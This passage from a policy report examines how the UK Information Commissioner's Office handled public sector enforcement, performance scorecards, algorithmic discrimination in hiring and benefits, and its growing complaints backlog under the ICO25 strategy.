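When Computer Weekly asked for a response, the ICO referred it to a June 2024 statement, in which the regulator said that it still fined public bodies where appropriate and used other tools to avoid diverting money from where it was needed most. It also promised to review the trial before deciding what to do next. The ICO restated its case for the policy but did not address the points about repeat offenders or AI.

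### Algorithms and facial recognition in the published cases

The ICO's review describes no fine or reprimand over a biased algorithm. The most common reason for a reprimand was disclosing personal data to the wrong person, with 21 cases. Another 13 reprimands to public bodies were about people's requests for their own data, eight were about inaccurate records, and six were about staff using unauthorised apps.

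The closest case to AI-driven discrimination came just after the trial. The ICO reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex for introducing facial recognition without carrying out a legally required risk assessment or obtaining students' explicit consent, according to Computer Weekly. The ICO applied its public sector approach to the school. The published reasons concern how the school introduced the technology, not whether it worked less well for some groups of students.

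The ICO did issue binding orders over other forms of monitoring. It sent an enforcement notice to the Home Office over the GPS tagging of migrants, and another to Serco, a private company, for using facial recognition and fingerprints to monitor staff. The Home Office case shows that the policy did not prevent strong action against a public body. But neither order concerned discrimination by an algorithm, and the much larger number of cases about emails, spreadsheets and backlogs suggests that enforcement mostly followed reported mistakes. Organisations must report certain data breaches to the ICO, but a biased risk score may produce no incident to report.

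### The decision to continue

On the day the review came out, Edwards (2024) announced in *Statement on the public sector approach* that the policy would continue. He accepted that the ICO had to reach more organisations outside central government and make clearer when it would issue fines. The ICO (2024) consulted until 31 January 2025 on which organisations the policy should cover and what should count as egregious.

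The final policy, the ICO's *Public sector approach* (2025), came out on 11 November 2025, more than nine months after the consultation closed. It covers bodies that the Data Protection Act 2018 defines as public authorities or public bodies, but not charities or parish councils. The ICO will consider three main factors in deciding whether a breach is egregious:

- actual or potential harm to people;
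- intent or a high degree of negligence;
- relevant previous breaches.

The ICO added that a breach is more likely to be egregious if it resembles an earlier one. This partly addresses the complaint about repeat offenders, but the ICO did not adopt the proposed limit of one reprimand. It also made the discount part of the final check on whether a fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, whereas in the PSNI case it had applied the discount after that check. The ICO may now reduce a fine or leave it unchanged, but it still describes the choice as a matter of judgement and gives no formula.

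Edwards defended the decision in the ICO's *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025), arguing that the ICO could also put pressure on public bodies through senior officials, select committees and Parliament. As evidence of progress, Edwards cited work with Scottish councils on people's requests for their data, after which almost half of the councils reached at least 90% compliance. This is encouraging, but more than half were still below 90%, and Edwards gave no earlier figure for comparison.

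The policy was unchanged in July 2026. Its most important provision for AI lists "actual or potential discrimination or bias arising from automated decision-making" as an example of harm that could justify a fine. A benefits department that used a discriminatory algorithm could therefore be fined even under the lenient policy, and the ICO would not necessarily have to show that the bias had already harmed anyone. But the ICO would first have to investigate and find a breach of data protection law, which its 2023 inquiry into benefits algorithms had not done.

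## What the annual reports and scorecards measured

Under ICO25, the ICO reported on itself through an annual report to Parliament and a quarterly scorecard comparing its results with targets. The scorecard tracked how quickly the ICO answered complaints, calls and letters, but included no measure of discrimination by algorithms.

### How the ICO asked people to judge it

In the ICO's *How we will know if we have achieved our objectives?*, the regulator invited people to judge it on three things:

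- sentiment, or what people know and think about the ICO and their rights;
- outcomes, or what changes for people and organisations because of its work;
- performance, or the speed and volume of its services.

The ICO said that its outcome measures would draw on "objective research" and cover whether its interventions had improved standards. These could have included a measure of AI-driven discrimination, such as whether hiring tools were less biased a year after an audit. The ICO attached other measures to its objective of safeguarding people. The table gives their results from its scorecard for the fourth quarter of 2024/25, which ended in March 2025.

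| Measure | Target | Result for 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection complaints answered within 90 days | 80% | 30.0% |
| Data protection complaints answered within six months | 90% | 98.4% |
| Open complaints more than 12 months old | Under 1% | 0.1% |
| Complaints about the ICO that the parliamentary ombudsman did not uphold | 100% | 100% |
| Complaints about the ICO's service answered within 30 days | 90% | 87.9% |
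| Investigations closed within 12 months | 95% | 87.3% |
| Requests for the ICO's own information answered on time | 100% | 98.4% |
| Customer satisfaction score | 74 | 69.2 |
| Public awareness of all data protection rights | None | 16%, up from 14% |
| People who had used at least one data protection right | None | 76%, unchanged |
| People who knew at least a little about what the ICO does | None | 26%, up from 22% |
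| Diversity of the people using the ICO's services | None | Not measured |

If many employers adopted a hiring tool that unfairly rejected disabled applicants, these figures might not change, because most of the applicants would not know that software was responsible. Thousands of complaints might slow the ICO down and lower the 90-day figure, but any other surge in complaints would have the same effect. If the employers then dropped the tool, no measure would record the improvement.

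The 12-month target for investigations could discourage the work needed to find bias. A thorough comparison of error rates across thousands of benefit claims might take more than a year, while an investigation that closes in three months meets the target even if nobody compared results between groups of people.

The figure for people using their rights is also a poor match for what the ICO set out to measure. The ICO wanted to know how many people could use their rights "effectively", as shown by fewer upheld complaints, but it published the share of survey respondents who had used at least one right, most commonly by stopping marketing emails. People who can unsubscribe from a mailing list may not know how to challenge an automated rejection.

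Two of the measures were meant to cover vulnerable or underrepresented people. The ICO said that its measure of awareness would pay "particular attention" to such groups, but its scorecard gave only national figures. The ICO could have broken these down, since the survey results in its *Information Commissioner's Annual Report and Financial Statements 2023/24* (2024) compare some answers by disability and vulnerability. The other measure was the diversity of the ICO's customers, which the ICO said it did not currently measure but might be able to with new online tools. A year later, the main table of lasting measures in the ICO's *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* omitted customer diversity. Even a good figure would have described only the people who contacted the ICO and could not have shown who suffered discrimination.

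### How the colours worked

The ICO rated a result green if it met the target, amber if it was within 10% of the target and red if it was further away. Red does not show how far a result missed its target: the 30.0% for complaints was red, and 69% would have been too. For targets of "less than 1%", green meant up to 1%, amber 1% to 2% and red anything above that.

The colours in the scorecard describe only the latest quarter. Between January and March 2025, the ICO closed 13 of 17 investigations on time (76.5%), which was red. Over the whole year, it closed 96 of 110 on time (87.3%), which was amber.

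Only the performance measures had targets, so only they were given colour ratings. The ICO described the rise in awareness of rights from 14% to 16% as statistically significant, but had not said what level would count as success. In the same survey, 24% of people had not heard of any of the rights tested.

The ICO could also earn a green rating while much of the work was unfinished. Its target was for organisations to have completed, or be working on, 80% of the audit recommendations they had accepted. In the last quarter of 2024/25, it followed up 274 recommendations. Organisations had completed 187 and started another 77, so the ICO scored 96%. If it had counted only completed recommendations, it would have scored 68%. The measure combined audits of every kind, so there is no separate result for the makers of recruitment software.

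### AI in the annual reports

The ICO had promised to report progress in its 2022/23 annual report, but that report covered only the first half of the action plan's year. That period included the benefits inquiry and the updated fairness guidance, but not the audits of recruitment software.

Those audits were under way in 2023/24. The ICO wrote two sentences about them in that year's report, in the chapter on safeguarding people. It said it had audited the use of AI in recruitment and expected to publish its findings later in 2024. The passage has no figures and does not mention discrimination or the promise made in 2022.

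By then, generative AI had taken up much of the ICO's attention. Edwards opened the report with the rapid growth of ChatGPT and wrote that many organisations, including the ICO, had seen their agendas "disrupted and diverted". The report's list of the year's events still mentions discrimination, but in connection with technologies that monitor the brain. The ICO's examples of projects by its Pace teams concerned private investigators, the tagging of migrants, and period and fertility apps, rather than hiring or benefits.

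The ICO's "priority areas" of 2023/24 became three "causes" in its *Information Commissioner’s Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024/25* (2025): children's privacy, AI and biometrics, and online tracking. In an internal survey in summer 2024, 73% of respondents were aware of the causes, and 53% clearly understood the ICO25 strategy and its objectives.

The ICO described the AI cause as supporting innovative technologies that comply with the law, providing "regulatory certainty", building public trust and preventing harm. The description did not mention discrimination, jobs or benefits. Its highlights for the cause were guidance on people's rights, a consultation on generative AI and a commitment to give businesses more certainty. The recruitment audits appear in the review of the year's performance only as a milestone for November 2024 and in a list of published audit findings.

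Paul Arnold, the chief executive, who had temporarily taken on Edwards's responsibilities, wrote the foreword for 2025/26. Arnold (2026), in *Temporary Acting Accounting Officer’s foreword*, began with the example of an algorithm deciding whether someone gets "a loan or a job interview", which was close to the concern in the 2022 plan. But when he turned to the ICO's work on AI, he emphasised certainty for responsible developers and a single set of rules for businesses. The ICO's *A year in review* listed its AI and biometrics strategy under innovation and economic growth, not under safeguarding people.

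The full report has more on automated decisions. The ICO reported auditing their use in recruitment and central government, according to *The ICO at a turning point* (Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by lawyers at Stephenson Harwood. "Audit" may be too strong for the recruitment work, since the ICO said its discussions with employers were not an audit.

| Annual report | What it covers on hiring and algorithms | Form | Link to the 2022 promise |
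|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | The audits of recruitment software | Two sentences of narrative | None in that passage |
| 2024/25 | The recommendations from those audits | A milestone and an item in a list | None in either place |
| 2025/26 | An algorithm deciding on loans and interviews; reviews of automated decisions in recruitment and central government | An example in the foreword, and narrative | None in the foreword or opening review |

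The ICO may still have been interested in discrimination despite the new wording. It had put some of its AI work under the business objective from the start, and its fining policy of November 2025 treats bias in automated decisions as a serious harm. But a cause as broad as "AI and biometrics" makes it easier to report progress without any change for job applicants or benefit claimants. In early 2026, the ICO reported two pieces of work under this cause, its discussions with the developers of large AI models and its consultation on guidance about automated decisions. The guidance does concern applicants and claimants, but only as advice to organisations.

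The ICO had also expected to use the 2025/26 report to set out its achievements over the whole of ICO25, but the report's opening review covers only the plan's fourth year.

### The complaints backlog

The ICO's most visible failure had little to do with AI. In 2022/23, it closed more data protection complaints than it received and ended the year with 3,558 open. The backlog then grew every year:

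| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 39,721 | 42,315 | 76,743 |
| Open at the end of the year | 9,168 | About 16,000 | 31,321 |
| Answered within 90 days | 84.8% | 30.0% | 27.4% |
| Answered within six months | 99.7% | 98.4% | 69.5% |

The ICO blamed the 2024/25 fall in the 90-day figure on rising demand and difficulty filling vacancies. Complaints rose by only 7% that year, so demand alone seems unlikely to explain why the figure fell by more than half. Demand is a better explanation for 2025/26, when complaints rose by 81%.

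Bishop and colleagues report that the ICO saw the increase partly as a sign that people knew more about their rights and were more confident in using them. The ICO's own survey gives limited support to this view. The share of people who knew at least a little about the ICO rose from 26% to 29%, but awareness of all data protection rights stayed at 16%.

The ICO introduced a process that concentrates on the complaints involving the greatest harm. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that critics had called this approach a "digital bin" and that the ICO faced a threat of legal action. In August, the ICO said it had not received the resources to deal with "unprecedented" demand, according to Civil Service World's *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds* (2026). It had ended 2025/26 with a £5.5 million surplus,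 mostly from higher than expected income, so a lack of money was probably not the only constraint on its data protection work.

The backlog matters for AI-driven discrimination because complaints are one way the ICO can learn about a biased system. A single automated rejection may look minor to someone sorting complaints by harm, and staff are less likely to connect similar cases that are still in a queue or were closed with standard advice.

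### Investigations and fines

The target for closing investigations within 12 months is a percentage, so it does not measure changes in the number closed, which dropped sharply. The ICO concluded 43 investigations under the UK GDPR in 2024/25, down from 285 the year before. Reprimands fell from 31 to nine and fines from three to two.

The legal scholar David Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024/25*, called this a "severe and serious weakening" of regulation and noted that the ICO had issued no enforcement notices under the UK GDPR that year. The ICO attributed the fall in investigations to a new process for choosing the cases with the most impact on the public. It also concluded 204 "incidents", up from 80, so part of the fall may come from how it classified its cases, though that would not explain the drop in reprimands.

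Enforcement increased in 2025/26. Bishop and colleagues counted eight fines under the UK GDPR, worth £32.4 million, and two enforcement notices. There were also ten fines, worth £1.4 million, under the rules on electronic marketing. Reddit's £14.47 million fine over children's data and the outsourcing company Capita's £14 million fine over a cyberattack made up almost nine-tenths of the UK GDPR total. Bishop and colleagues were unsure whether the increase would last or whether several investigations had happened to end in the same year. MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026) reported that £18.3 million of the fines were still under appeal.

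The UK GDPR fines that Bishop and colleagues describe concern data security and children's privacy. The ICO was also investigating the generative AI system Grok, including its safeguards against harmful outputs that use personal data. That AI case was significant, but it did not concern unfair decisions about jobs or benefits.

### The estimate of £233 million

The ICO estimated that its work had produced up to about £233 million of economic value for UK businesses over five years, or around £47 million a year on average. It added up the costs that a selection of its activities had saved businesses and the extra revenue from new opportunities. An earlier estimate, from April 2024, was up to about £140 million over five years.

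Spread evenly, the later estimate of £233 million comes to about £140 million over three years, which would beat Edwards's pledge to save businesses at least £100 million in that time. The earlier estimate comes to £84 million, which would fall short. Neither figure is a fair test of the pledge, because the pledge covered only savings and the £233 million also includes new revenue. The estimates are also upper limits, but Arnold and the ICO's review of the year both left out the words "up to" and presented £233 million as the estimate itself.

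Estimates of savings can depend heavily on one assumption. In 2023/24, the ICO said its online tool for requesting copies of personal data could save UK organisations around £37 million a year if it cut the cost of each request by 1%. Government research had estimated that cost at £75 for smaller businesses and £375 for large ones, so a 1% saving would be 75p to £3.75 per request. Even at £3.75 each, it would take nearly 10 million requests a year to save £37 million. Just over 15,000 people used the tool in its first six months.

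The ICO's headline results for 2025/26 included no similar estimate of the value of preventing harm to job applicants or benefit claimants. This would be hard to estimate because the ICO would need to know how many people a biased system had wrongly rejected and what they had lost. But reporting only the benefits to business makes ICO25 look more successful at helping business than at protecting vulnerable people.

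### Whether the measures were useful

The scorecards made it easier to hold the ICO to account for its services. They were public, came out every quarter and used many of the same measures from year to year. Months before the annual report came out, readers could see that the share of complaints answered within 90 days had fallen from 64.8% in early 2024 to 12.3% at the end of that year. The ICO also restored its six-month measure in 2024/25. This was green at first, while the 90-day measure was red, but by the following year the delays had spread and both were red.

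Year-on-year comparisons were not always reliable. The ICO's *Performance overview* for 2025/26 lists 309,417 calls answered the year before, but the ICO's own scorecard lists 278,293. The higher figure matches the total for 2022/23. The error makes calls answered appear to have fallen by 11%, when they fell by less than 1%.

The ICO's performance measures largely counted activity rather than results, which is the usual objection to such measures. The ICO did report some results elsewhere. It said that 979 of the UK's 1,000 most popular websites met its rules on cookies, the small files that sites use to track visitors, and that changes by online platforms had improved the privacy of over 11 million children.

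Hiring software is harder to check than cookie banners. Anyone can visit a website and see whether it offers a proper choice about cookies, but testing a hiring tool for bias requires reliable data about applicants, and the ICO's auditors found that suppliers often lacked it. The ICO could still have reported simpler measures, such as how many of the audited suppliers had since tested their tools on accurate data, or how many of the 16 employers that were probably making solely automated decisions had introduced the required safeguards.

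Besides the scorecards, the ICO published four assessments in 2024/25 of work it had already carried out, and in early 2026 a draft assessment of the likely effects of its guidance on automated decisions. Such assessments can cover one policy in more depth than a quarterly table, but an assessment made before guidance takes effect can only predict whether employers will follow it.

Outside scrutiny covered questions other than whether hiring tools became fairer. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, audits the ICO's financial statements and reports on them to Parliament. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised UK regulation of AI as a whole.

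Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO* says that more than 70 organisations and experts have demanded an inquiry into the ICO, and that the ICO took "regulatory action" in only one of 25,582 complaints in 2024. The ICO's own figures for 2024/25 show "informal action" in 33% of the complaints it finished, which is compatible with the campaigners' count if the campaigners excluded informal action. By the summer of 2026, a review of the ICO's culture, accountability and governance was also under way, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had taken responsibility for it.
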